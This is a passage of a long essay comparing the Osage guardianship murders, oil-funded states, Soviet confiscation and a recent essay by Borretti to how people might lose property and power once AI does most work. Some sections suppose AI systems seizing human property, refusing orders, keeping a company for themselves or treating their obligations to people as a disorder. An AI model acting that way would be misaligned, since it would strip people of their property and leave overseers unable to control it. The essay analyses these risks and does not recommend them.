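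The state charged another of Hale's nephews with Anna's murder. Hale posted his bond, and the nephew was acquitted. The tribal council then asked the federal government for help. Witnesses were so frightened that federal agents worked undercover, one as an insurance salesman who sold real policies. Courts eventually convicted Hale, Ernest Burkhart and two other men.

The federal case against Hale depended on where one victim, Henry Roan, had died. In 1926 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government could prosecute the murder of a Native American on an allotment whose owner still needed federal permission to sell. The restriction that marked the Osage as incompetent therefore also allowed some of their killers to be tried in federal courts instead of local ones.

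The FBI counted two dozen suspicious deaths, and later investigators suspect there may have been hundreds. The American Bar Association describes a young state with weak institutions, where corruption reached prosecutors and doctors. Corrupt doctors may have recorded some killings as illness.

### What Congress changed in 1925

Bonnin's report led directly to hearings, according to the catalogue entry for the House Committee on Indian Affairs' *Investigation of the administration of Indian affairs in the state of Oklahoma* (1924). Three months after the hearings opened, Congress passed *An Act To amend the Act of Congress of March 3, 1921* (1925). The act required guardians to get written approval from both the court and the federal superintendent for everything they spent. It gave them 30 days to produce full accounts and made them return whatever they had received above $4,000 a year for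 an adult or $2,000 for a child. It also barred anyone convicted of killing an Osage from inheriting from the victim, and allowed only heirs of Indian descent to inherit from an Osage of half or more Indian ancestry.

The last rule exempted existing spouses, who had the most immediate motive. The bar on killers applied only after a conviction, and convictions were rare.

The law also moved power over Osage money from guardians to the federal agency, so the Osage still did not control it themselves. If an Osage without a certificate took on a debt, it was invalid unless the Secretary of the Interior approved it. The agency could now pay medical bills out of the money it held for these Osages, and Bailey found that it paid whatever doctors charged. Just over a thousand people ran up $2.3 million in medical bills between 1926 and 1930. Some Osages had merchants and doctors bill the agency for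 goods and services that were never supplied, then hand over part of the payment in cash. According to Bailey, this was the only way these owners could get at their savings.

### Compensation after eight decades

The Osage tribe sued the federal government in 1999 and 2000 for mismanaging the tribe's trust. By 2010 the tribe had won judgments of about $331 million, and the next year the government settled the litigation for $380 million, according to the Department of the Interior's *United States and Osage Tribe Announce $380 Million Settlement* (2011). After lawyers' fees, the settlement paid $155,136 per headright.

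That was a substantial sum, and the Osage obtained it through a court system in which they had standing to sue the government that had wronged them. But it did not repay what the guardians stole. The judgments covered claims from 1972 to 2000, and the court had found that the government failed to collect all the royalties due and to invest them properly. Every headright received the same amount, so a family ruined by a guardian got no more per headright than one that had never had a guardian. If the missing $8 million had earned 4 per cent a year from 1924, it would have grown to about $240 million by 2011.

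Individual owners have done less well than the tribe. Frizzell ruled in 2015 that they could demand an account of the trust's money. Some then sued for damages, and in 2022 an appeal court revived their case (summarised in Justia's *Fletcher v. United States*, 2022). The claims court later dismissed it again (filings in Turtle Talk's *Federal Claims Court Dismisses Osage Headrights Trust Breach Suit*). Congress now limits what non-Osages can inherit, but non-Osages still own some headrights, and most people of Osage descent own none.

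### The Tasmanians, and peoples already inside the system

Guive Assadi, who wrote *The case for AI property rights*, thinks the worst losses in history fell on peoples who were strangers to their conquerors. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He discussed this history in February 2026 on episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, where he argued that conquerors seldom take everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands until after the British had left India.

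His clearest exception is Tasmania. In Assadi's telling, rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many skills. Some anthropologists think the Tasmanians could no longer make fire, though others dispute this. When British settlers arrived around 1800, they found no government to negotiate with. Settlers and Tasmanians killed one another in scattered fights until few Tasmanians were left, and the British moved the survivors to a penal colony on another island, where they died out. Assadi calls the Tasmanians "pretty much extinct", though he mentions a surviving community descended from Tasmanian women and seal hunters.

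Assadi thinks people facing advanced AI would be better placed than the Tasmanians, who were far less capable than the British from the first day and had never shared a system of property with them. Filan pointed out that the gap in ability between people and AI will presumably become that large at some point. Assadi agreed, but expects that people and AI systems will have lived under the same property law for a long time by then. His argument therefore depends heavily on that period of shared law.

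The Osage were already part of the property system. They had bought their land, and by the 1880s many were living partly on rent from white tenant farmers. They made wills, hired lawyers and, from 1921, held American citizenship. Their guardians had better English, more schooling and friends at the courthouse, but no greater natural ability. Half a century inside a property system still did not protect the Osage, which suggests that it is not enough to protect the weak.

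The Osage did far better than the Tasmanians, as Assadi could point out, and their heirs still collect royalties a century later. He also never claimed that insiders would keep everything, and he told Filan that taking part of a weaker group's property can be economically rational. The two cases therefore fit a modest version of his view, in which membership makes total loss less likely. They don't prove it, because they differ in many ways besides membership. Even a loss well short of total was enough to leave Martha Roberts destitute.

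The Osage case fits poorly with Assadi's explanation of why membership protects people. He argues that when one group of owners is robbed, all the others stop working and investing for fear of being next. In Osage County the others had no reason to fear this, because the law singled out people by ancestry and "competence", and white owners did not expect a judge to declare them incompetent. Oil companies' leases were also secure, because the theft took place after the companies had paid their royalties. The number of producing wells on the reservation rose from 5,859 to 8,579 in the two years to June 1922, while guardians were stealing from the proceeds.

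A future law could single out human beings in a similar way. It might require anyone who couldn't follow a company's accounts to act through an approved AI guardian, without restricting property owned by AI systems. Such a law would be easier to defend than Oklahoma's, because people really might be unable to follow the accounts. Assadi expects weaker AI systems to resist measures against people because they fear becoming obsolete too, but few of them would fail a test of reading accounts, so this law might not threaten them.

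Assadi and Filan also discussed the Cherokees, who had treaties with the United States, took up modern farming and set up a government on the American model. President Andrew Jackson expelled them anyway. Assadi considers the expulsion irrational as well as unjust, because it gave every tribe further west a reason to fight instead of negotiating. Filan replied that even irrational seizures can spread. If each of 100 AI systems independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to seize human property, the chance of at least one attempt would be 39 per cent, and the first attempt could then make others more likely.

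Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AI systems might police one another, as the American government should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land. But when officials tried to clear squatters from the Osage reservation in Kansas in the 1860s, an agent reported that "for every one leaving five come in."

### What AI might not repeat

Racism shaped every stage of these events, from the definition of competence to the juries, but AI systems may have no similar prejudice against people. Assadi doesn't rule out "AI nationalist ideologies", but nobody has a good reason to predict them. Still, the guardians didn't need to hate their wards to steal from them. A storekeeper who charged his ward four times the normal price needed only the power to do it and a judge who didn't object.

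The AI case may have no counterpart to the settlers, who wanted the land itself and had the votes to get it. AI systems might only trade with people, though they might also seek land.

Unlike the tribes, people today still write the laws and run the courts, so they could forbid compulsory guardianship, or let owners dismiss their guardians, well before AI systems manage most property. The Osage had to ask Congress for such changes after the money was gone.

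The Osage, however, could appeal past Oklahoma to the federal government. Congress and the federal agents had the power to overrule a county judge and gained little from the guardians' business. If AI systems ran the county court, the police and the national government, people in the same trouble might find no higher authority with both the power and a reason to help them.

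## Oil states: governments that do not depend on their people's work

Most governments need their people to work, because workers pay taxes and serve as soldiers, police officers and clerks. A government with enough oil can manage without most of those taxes, so oil states offer the closest available evidence of how governments treat people whose work they don't need.

Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, because its government lives on income from a resource as a landlord lives on rent. Suppose a year of secondary school costs $10,000 per pupil and raises that pupil's lifetime tax payments by $15,000 in today's money. A government that lives on taxes gains $5,000 by funding that year, even if its ministers care nothing for children. If the government lives on oil instead and doesn't tax wages, it loses the $10,000, and in twenty years it may face better-educated opponents.

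Many scholars therefore speak of a resource curse. As Smith and Waldner summarise it in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, the claim is that oil makes a state more likely to be autocratic and badly administered, to suffer civil conflict and to have slow economic growth.

### Equatorial Guinea, Oman and Norway

Between 1995 and 2014, Equatorial Guinea and Oman each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, according to *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023). Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each had a single autocratic ruler from then on. In Equatorial Guinea, the number of children who died young fell from 263 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 109 in 2010, when the average for sub-Saharan Africa was 89. In Oman, it fell from 159 to 9 over the same period, and the Middle Eastern average in 2010 was 32.

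When the oil money arrived in the 1990s, Equatorial Guinea had no institutions that could hold its government to account. Its first president, Francisco Macías Nguema, had killed or driven abroad perhaps a third of the population before his nephew, Teodoro Obiang, overthrew him in 1979. Eibl and Hertog write that Obiang's small circle kept the oil wealth for itself, that the state barely existed outside the security services, and that most people stayed in abject poverty. In 2014 Obiang's son agreed to give up a Malibu mansion and other assets, together worth about $30 million, to settle an American corruption case.

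Sultan Said, the first ruler of Oman to receive oil revenue, was hardly more generous. In 1968 he budgeted 75 per cent for defence, 1.3 per cent for health and 0.8 per cent for education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it educated the people. But a leftist rebellion had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and by 1970 a second movement was raiding cities elsewhere in the country. In July 1970 the Sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing and within days ordered schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year. Qaboos also kept enlarging the army, which had defeated the Dhofar rebels by 1976.

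Sultan Qaboos gave Omanis hospitals but no way to remove him from power. According to *Without Sultan Qaboos we would be Yemen*, the official story of a national rebirth under him actively excludes other ways of understanding the country's history. The other Gulf monarchies offer a similar bargain, in which citizens pay little or no income tax and often have government jobs, but have few political rights. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly 90% of the population and do most of the private sector's work.

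Gulf citizens live comfortably on the proceeds of other people's work, somewhat as people might after full automation. They have stayed well off for two generations with little power. The economy would stop without foreign workers, but they are worse off than citizens because the state can deport any of them and hire a replacement.

Norway put most of its oil money into a public investment fund. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), put the fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. A 3 per cent return yields about $9,000 per person a year, close to what Equatorial Guinea and Oman were taking in. Norway spends the income on public services, whereas Alaska's fund pays residents a dividend. Norway ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, health and education.

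Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised its finance ministry, says it had been one since independence in 1905, with little corruption, a working legal system and a press that scrutinised the government. He finds it hard to judge how far other countries could copy Norway. Aytac, Mousseau and Orsun (2016) point out that rentier state theory doesn't explain why Norway, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States didn't become like Saudi Arabia.

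A partial explanation is that Norway doesn't depend heavily on oil. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the government's revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Most of the rest of Norway's revenue comes from an economy in which Norwegians work.

### The dispute over the resource curse

Three countries are too few to show whether oil itself does the damage. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions, is associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. The finding about regimes applies to the survival of dictatorships, not the collapse of democracies.

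Much of the early evidence came from comparing countries. Saudi Arabia has more oil than Denmark and is less democratic, but the two also differ in their neighbours, religion and several centuries of history, any of which might be the real cause. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past, which removes the influence of anything about a country that stays fixed. Using data going back to 1800, they found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with weaker democracy or with less complete transitions to it. The study appeared in a journal in 2011 and remains the best-known challenge to the resource curse.

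Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross reanalysed the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but find a pronounced curse since about 1980. They argue that this is because governments in developing countries gained control of the oil profits only in the 1970s. If so, a long historical average mixes decades when oil money reached the ruler with decades when it mostly didn't. Lall, who filled gaps in the data with sets of plausible estimates, also found a negative relationship between oil and democracy after the nationalisations of the 1970s.

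Before-and-after comparisons can also miss oil's effect. If oil keeps in power a king who would otherwise have fallen, his country's record shows no change. Researchers can detect the effect only by comparing the country with the trend elsewhere.

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was spreading generally during this period, but after 15 years these countries' democracy scores had also risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among larger producers. The timing of the decline depends heavily on geology, so it is less likely to reflect a country's politics, although war and bad management can also cut production.

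The amount of oil also seems to matter. Pinckney (2020), in *Curving the Resource Curse*, found that oil appears to suppress major nonviolent protest only at relatively high levels. There is good evidence that large government oil revenues have helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. The evidence that they turn established democracies into dictatorships is much weaker. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

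### When AI supplies the revenue

Drago and Laine give two reasons why governments and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money as taxpayers or employees, and they can threaten those in charge by voting or revolting. Governments that depend on productive citizens build schools, roads and reliable courts. Technology companies give programmers high salaries and free meals because a rival would otherwise hire them.

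AGI would weaken the first reason. Companies would buy AI labour instead of hiring, and governments would collect most of their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. This would be a large change, since corporate taxes made up only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Parents might still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine argue that this wouldn't save the schools, because the state would no longer gain anything by paying for them. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

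They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could do the administrative and military work too, and it wouldn't run out.

Competition between states adds to the pressure. A state that taxed its AI companies to support its people might fall behind one that let them reinvest everything. Drago and Laine cite research on ancient warfare in which scarce bronze favoured small warrior elites, while cheaper iron later allowed mass armies and spread power more widely. States had to adopt whichever arrangement won battles, regardless of how it affected most people's welfare.

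However, supporting people might cost too little for this to matter much. Suppose a country invests half its output and grows 30 per cent a year. If it moves 1 per cent of output from investment to payments for its citizens, and growth falls in proportion, it will grow 29.4 per cent a year. After 20 years its economy will be about 9 per cent smaller than that of an otherwise identical rival. The rival might exploit that gap in a close arms race, but a 9 per cent difference wouldn't usually decide a war. The more serious problem is that a government might choose to keep the 1 per cent.

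Drago and Laine regard the loss of public investment as the default outcome. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho treats a similar collapse of democratic institutions as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome. Evidence from oil states can't settle which view is right, because every oil state has needed human officials and soldiers.

### How losses in one area spread to others

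*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from governments to the economy and culture. It distinguishes two ways people keep large institutions working for them. People deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to function, which limits how badly they can treat people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it missing.

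People lose their wages and with them most of their power as customers. Strikes stop working once a company can replace the strikers with AI. Firms and workers who expect a job to disappear may also stop investing in human skills years beforehand, which makes people less useful sooner.

The state no longer needs people for taxes, force or law. At present, a government can't provoke its army and police too far, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. An individual officer can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces remove both limits if they obey whoever is in charge, and AI surveillance could help them stop a protest before it starts. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens couldn't follow them without an AI of their own.

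Culture has also depended on people, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined the communities holding it usually died out with them. If AI systems write most of what people read and pass ideas among themselves, a harmful belief could keep spreading without a healthy human population.

Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use some of the money to lobby for looser rules and make the change popular. The government grows more dependent on those companies for revenue and less inclined to restrain them. People who get their news and much of their companionship from AI systems may find it harder to organise.

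The obvious remedies can also replace one problem with another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a generous income, poverty disappears, but citizens who used to finance the government now depend on it for their living. The government then has more influence over them than they have over it.

Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome relative disempowerment if people lose share and power but remain rich, and absolute disempowerment if they lose their material welfare as well.

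In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in this account each loss leads to another and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people would interpret what was happening, form movements and fight back, and that the mere expectation of advanced AI might cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that pressure in each area would weaken resistance in the others. That answer is convincing for the later stages, once machines staff the police, but less convincing for the early ones, when workers can still strike and voters still choose who writes the rules. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the backlash comes in time.

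### What happens to an owner's title

A shareholder depends on the same courts and police as everyone else. Drago and Laine count courts that protect property, along with schools and roads, among the things governments build to make citizens productive. When citizens stop producing, the government loses that reason to protect what they own. A share certificate, like a welfare payment, is then worth something only as long as the state honours it.

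Owners of the most useful assets would be safer. Drago and Laine expect land, energy, data centres and robots to stay valuable to whoever holds power, and a government that wanted more of them would have to keep investors willing to build. Investors could also threaten to go elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor then puts all new money in the other country, it will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the country that raised taxes after around a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, or in less than a year if capital earns 100 per cent.

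A pensioner with a small holding in an index fund cannot make that threat. She is fairly safe as long as the law that protects large investors also covers her, but governments can protect them without protecting her. Obiang's government needed the equipment and skill of American oil companies, which operated in Equatorial Guinea for decades while most of its people had no protection from the state. In Oklahoma, the law protected the oil companies' leases but let guardians rob the Osage.

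A government also doesn't have to seize property outright, as the Soviet state did. It could leave the pensioner as the legal owner of her shares but let a dispute over them wait ten years for a hearing, while cases that matter to a data-centre company take a week.

### Whether democracy depends on workers' leverage

Much of this argument rests on a theory of democracy's origins that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed and the AI researcher Ben Garfinkel applied to automation. As Trammell and Patel summarise it, industrialisation gave economic power to a large number of workers who could easily organise. An elite facing unrest could offer them higher wages or a new benefit, but the workers had reason to expect it to withdraw the concession once the unrest ended. Giving them the vote made the promise more believable, because they could then defend the benefit at every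 election. On this theory, if AI removes workers' economic power, they will eventually lose their political power too.

Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that governments built schools and extended political rights because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. South Korea and Taiwan invested heavily in education under authoritarian governments, and both became democracies within about two generations.

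The theory doesn't explain every case. India gave all adults the vote when most of its people were poor farmers with little industrial bargaining power. The Gulf's foreign workers are indispensable as a group but cannot vote. Being needed seems to help people gain political rights mainly when they can organise and the government can't easily replace them. The theory is still worrying, because full automation would remove this support for political rights everywhere at once.

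In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) reply that nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour employers don't value highly, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. A rich citizen who evades tax faces a legal system that all the other taxpayers finance, and each of them pays partly because the same system would punish them too. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop this arrangement from lasting indefinitely, though they understand why people might want a stronger guarantee.

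People with severe lifelong disabilities are better evidence than pensioners that a state can go on helping people from whom it gains nothing. Pensioners vote in large numbers and paid taxes for decades, and most of the workers who support them expect to be old one day. Many severely disabled people have never held a job, and most taxpayers will never be in their position, yet rich democracies support them, though often ungenerously. But disabled people have relatives and friends who work and vote, and after full automation nobody would have a working relative to speak up for them. The comparison therefore applies to full automation only if elections still decide who governs.

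Trammell and Patel's bolder reply is that real power may come from being needed for production or from being able to cause enough destruction, and that the second kind could stay widespread after the first has gone. They give the deliberately alarming example of a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. They hope for a system in which people keep enough power to demand a say in the laws without being able to devastate the world. They compare this to exercise, which people used to get through physical work and now have to get at the gym. One proposal of this kind is a device that would let citizens switch off machines they own.

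Oman supports part of this reply. The rebels mattered mainly because they might overthrow the Sultan, rather than for their value as workers. Eibl and Hertog also tested the idea on countries around the world. In oil-rich states that faced an organised mass movement seeking to take over the central government, secondary-school enrolment over the next 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich states without such a threat. They found no consistent gain where the rebels wanted to secede, or in countries without oil.

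Eibl and Hertog would not expect a lone blackmailer or brief unrest to produce lasting benefits, because rulers respond to permanent organisations with mass support that they can't easily suppress. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to make suppression much easier. They also doubt that a frightened regime's concessions would last, since it could return to repression later. Eibl and Hertog found, however, that welfare programmes have often lasted because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. That protection would weaken if the state could break up any rally, so their finding answers Drago and Laine only if people can still cause disruption once policing is automated.

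Norway's record is another reason for hope, because a country that is already democratic may be able to absorb enormous wealth without losing its institutions. Many of the countries likely to collect the first large revenues from AI are democracies with long-established courts and a free press, so they are closer to Norway in 1970 than to Equatorial Guinea in 1990. They could also write rules for the money while their governments still need workers. Karl (2007) recommends a similar "fiscal social contract" for oil states, based on transparency about where the money goes.

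Norway's government still depends on its people. Norwegians pay most of the taxes and staff the ministries, the courts and the army, so a government that tried to keep the oil money for itself would need thousands of them to cooperate. Good institutions have kept Norway's oil wealth in public hands for half a century with that safeguard in place, but no country has yet shown that such institutions would do so without it.

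## Soviet confiscation, and what changes when machines keep working

After taking power in Russia in November 1917, the Bolsheviks confiscated private property, and by 1921 the country's large factories were producing about a fifth as much as before the First World War. The collapse became a standard warning against confiscation. Owners who lose their property, or fear losing it, stop working and investing, and the state can end up with less than it would have collected in taxes. AI systems might keep working no matter who owned them, which would make the warning much weaker.

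### War communism

The Bolshevik government abolished the landlords' ownership of land without compensation on its second day in power. It took over the banks in December 1917 and large-scale industry in June 1918. From January 1919 it set each province a quota of grain and sent armed detachments into the villages to collect it. By November 1920 it was taking workshops with more than ten workers, or more than five if the workshop had an engine. Historians call the policies of 1918 to 1921 war communism and still disagree about how much of them the Bolsheviks planned and how much they improvised to feed an army.

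Guive Assadi relies on this episode in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and Moscow and Petrograd (now St Petersburg) lost almost 60 per cent of their people.

Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR* reports that between 1913 and 1921 output fell by 79 per cent in large-scale industry, 69 per cent in industry as a whole and 40 per cent in farming. Assadi's figure of 80 per cent is therefore about right for large-scale industry but too high for all industry. Petrograd lost about two-thirds of its people and Moscow about half, a combined loss of just under 60 per cent.

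It is much harder to say how much of this the seizures caused. Russia was at war almost continuously from 1914 to 1920. The Bolsheviks' enemies held the Donets coal and Baku oil fields for long stretches of the civil war, and factories stopped for lack of fuel. The Red Army had taken about five million men by 1920, and in 1921 a drought ruined the harvest. Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison, in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (2011), found that the economy held up better during the world war than earlier scholars had thought, and did correspondingly worse during the civil war. That puts most of the damage in the years of confiscation, but those were also the years of the worst fighting inside Russia.

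In March 1921 Lenin replaced the grain quotas with a fixed tax and let peasants sell whatever was left. Small businesses returned to private hands, but the state kept the large factories, the banks and foreign trade. Factory output had passed its 1913 level by 1926, according to Soviet figures that Nove reproduces. Those figures may overstate the recovery, and Markevich and Harrison conclude that the economy as a whole had not fully made up its losses by 1928. Even so, the big factories could hardly have recovered so far under state ownership if the loss of their private owners had been the main reason for the collapse. War, hunger and the breakdown of trade must explain much of the collapse.

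The case against seizure is stronger for grain. Peasants who expected to lose any surplus had little reason to grow one, and many sowed less. A peasant uprising in Tambov province and a mutiny by sailors at the Kronstadt naval base helped persuade Lenin to give up the grain quotas.

Factories needed willing people too. Workers left the cities for villages that had more food, and Lenin paid former managers and engineers high salaries because the government couldn't run industry without them. An AI workforce would not have left to find food or required high salaries, but it would have stopped for lack of fuel, as the looms did.

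### When seizure pays

Suppose some assets yield 10 a year and the state taxes the yield at 30 per cent, so it collects 3. If it seizes the assets and output falls by a fraction *x*, it receives

*10 × (1 − x)*

This is more than 3 whenever *x* is below 0.7. After an 80 per cent fall, the state has 2 and would have done better to keep taxing. After a 10 per cent fall, it has 9, three times what the tax brought in. In general, seizure brings in more than taxation if the fraction of output lost is smaller than the fraction that owners were keeping after tax, so a state that already taxes heavily has less to gain.

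But the sum leaves out reinvestment. Suppose the owners spent 5 of their 10 on replacing old machines and building new ones, paid 3 in tax and lived on the other 2. If the state confiscates the assets and wants them to keep growing at the same pace, it must spend that 5 itself.

| Fall in output after seizure | State's income | Left after reinvesting 5 | Tax without seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 | 3 |
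| 10% | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 20% | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 80% | 2 | −3 | 3 |

Seizure now leaves the state better off only if output falls by less than 20 per cent, because the state gains only what the owners were spending on themselves. In Trammell and Patel's economy, where the heaviest savers end up with nearly everything, those savers might spend very little on themselves. A state that seized their fortunes would control an enormous stock of capital but have little extra money to spend unless it accepted slower growth.

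A seizure can also frighten other owners. On AXRP, Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where all property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states have the votes to amend the constitution and share it out, which would give each of their residents about $3,000. Assadi again attributes their restraint to the fear of being next. Even mild alarm would be enough to make such a seizure a mistake. Suppose a country's assets yield 1,000 a year, taxed at 30 per cent. If the state seizes a company that yields 10 and a tenth of its output is lost, the state receives 9 instead of 3 in tax, a gain of 6 before reinvestment. If the other owners become nervous and their output falls by 2 per cent, the state loses about 6 in tax, which cancels the gain.

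Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, doubted that this would protect people in an automated economy. Alaskans and other Americans are in much the same position, so a threat to one group also threatens the other. But if AI systems did all the useful work, robbing people would not interrupt it. Proposals to give AI systems property raise the question of whether those systems would see the robbery as a threat to their own.

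Oil wells are the closest existing equivalent to assets that keep working for a new owner. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), by Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin, studied seizures between 1960 and 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was high and political institutions were weak.

Russia supplied a second example in this century. In October 2003 police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, and the state then broke up his oil company, Yukos, over tax claims. The state company Rosneft ended up with its main production business, and the wells kept pumping. Foreign investment in Russia rose over the next few years, so the fear of being next did not do the damage implied by Assadi's argument. Other tycoons could see that Khodorkovsky had challenged the president, and that they could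 probably keep their fortunes by staying out of politics. A state that seizes selectively may therefore avoid much of the economic damage that seizing everything would cause.

### A confiscation nobody at the factory notices

In his June 2026 essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, the software engineer Fernando Borretti follows this logic to its conclusion. He addresses people who hope to get rich, or to collect shares in an AI company, before automation closes off every other way up, and he thinks their shares will not keep them out of the underclass.

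Borretti's essay assumes full automation, perhaps by 2036, and pictures the resulting society as a pyramid. AI systems and robots form the base, a very thin layer of company owners is above them, and the state, which enforces property rights, is at the top. The state taxes production and pays welfare to everyone else, who spend it on food and housing from businesses that AI runs.

The owners in the middle have nothing to do. Aristocrats once supplied army officers, but machines can now plan and fight wars, and run companies and ministries. Then a war breaks out, and the state wants the owners' planes and factories. The owners sue, so the state arrests them and takes their shares. The next day, the board of Raytheon, an arms manufacturer, consists of generals and members of Congress, and the AI system that runs the company goes back to building missiles. Borretti compares such systems to bees,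 which return to work after the beekeeper has taken the honey.

The politicians and generals eventually lose control too. People need sleep and know only a fraction of what the machines know, so a state that waits for human decisions is slower than one that doesn't. In repeated conflicts, the state that has handed more decisions to machines has the advantage. Eventually the leaders are choosing from options that AI systems have prepared, and those systems can predict every word the leaders will say.

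Jan Kulveit, in a remark that Zvi quotes, calls the belief that your labour will always be valuable "cope level 1". Level 2 is believing the same of your shares in an AI company.

Economists have often taken the owner's income for granted when they ask who gains from machines. Ricardo first thought that machinery benefited every class, but changed his mind in a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. In his earlier view, landlords would gain from cheaper goods "provided the landlords had the same money rents". Borretti's essay is about that condition, and in it Borretti asks why anyone would go on paying the rent.

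### Whom the machines obey

The Raytheon story works only if the AI system obeys whoever the government's database lists as the owner, but such a system could be built differently. Suppose a general and the old board give it opposite orders while a lawsuit is pending. A system trained to obey the law might keep to its existing orders until a court ruled, which is roughly what Scott Alexander hopes for. A system trained to obey the company's founder might lock the general out. Borretti calls the system in the story aligned, but alignment alone doesn't determine whom it obeys. People will have to decide that before the crisis, and a government that foresees a conflict with owners has a strong reason to insist on its own choice.

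A state may also depend on foreign suppliers that it cannot seize. The most advanced AI chips come largely from Taiwan, and their makers depend on machines from one Dutch company. If an American government took over an AI company and foreign suppliers refused to deal with it, the data centres would run the next morning much as Borretti expects. But at the 30 per cent annual loss of value that Trammell and Patel quote for graphics chips, the equipment would be worth about half as much after two years. Output might barely fall at first, then fall further over time. A country that could build everything at home, or whose suppliers didn't mind the seizure, would not have this problem.

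### Useless owners and useful pretexts

On Borretti's premise, owners really contribute nothing to production. He allows that an economy in which people keep some productive niches might outperform one in which they don't, and he invites someone to make that case rigorously. But even if nobody does, the fact that owners contribute nothing isn't by itself a reason for a state to confiscate their property.

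War gives a government a reason to confiscate factories, because it then cares less about revenue than about what the factories make. But it can control production without taking ownership. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, an American president can require companies to put military orders first, and the government pays for what it buys. During the Second World War, the United States had car factories make tanks and aircraft while the companies' shareholders kept collecting dividends. This counts against Borretti's claim that states in mortal danger simply expropriate the powerless rich. It is not decisive, because the American government needed the car companies' managers and engineers in 1942, and the government in Borretti's scenario would not need such people.

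The number of owners also matters. A government that still faced elections could take a few dozen great fortunes far more easily than it could cancel everyone's retirement savings. Borretti imagines so few owners that nobody would defend them, and asks whether the dispossessed would rise up for billionaires they already hate, but most Americans own at least a few shares. Widespread ownership therefore offers some protection against seizure by elected politicians, and much less against seizure by generals.

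### Whether the rulers would follow

The last stage of the argument assumes that speed decides wars and that wars are frequent enough to eliminate slower countries. Nuclear weapons weaken both assumptions. A country with missiles on submarines can retaliate hours after an attack, so its leaders don't have to react within seconds to deter one. They could also let machines aim the guns and still decide for themselves whether to go to war. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments can break such promises, but this one shows that rivals can see a common interest in leaving that decision to people.

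Borretti makes a better point about the quality of human control. A president who can only choose from a machine's list of options has the same problem as the widow with the persuasive AI adviser, but the president's choices also direct an army. Such a president would have lost power despite keeping the title, even if the machine obeyed every order.

The essay is less consistent about what the machines are like. The confiscation works because AI systems are obedient and don't care who owns them. Later, Borretti argues that a superhuman mind would come to see its obligations to people as something like a compulsive disorder that needs a cure. Such a system might refuse the generals' orders or keep Raytheon for itself. Borretti replies that people would be helpless even if alignment worked perfectly, since they would live at the mercy of machines able to destroy them. But then the danger comes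 from the machines' power, and rulers replacing owners is only one of several ways it could arise.

Borretti also quotes Dean Ball, whom OpenAI hired to work on AI policy, as evidence that people in the industry expect humanity to be replaced. Ball described machines becoming "the primary actors" and found some beauty in the prospect, but he introduced the idea by saying "I don't necessarily believe this".

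### Two tests in court

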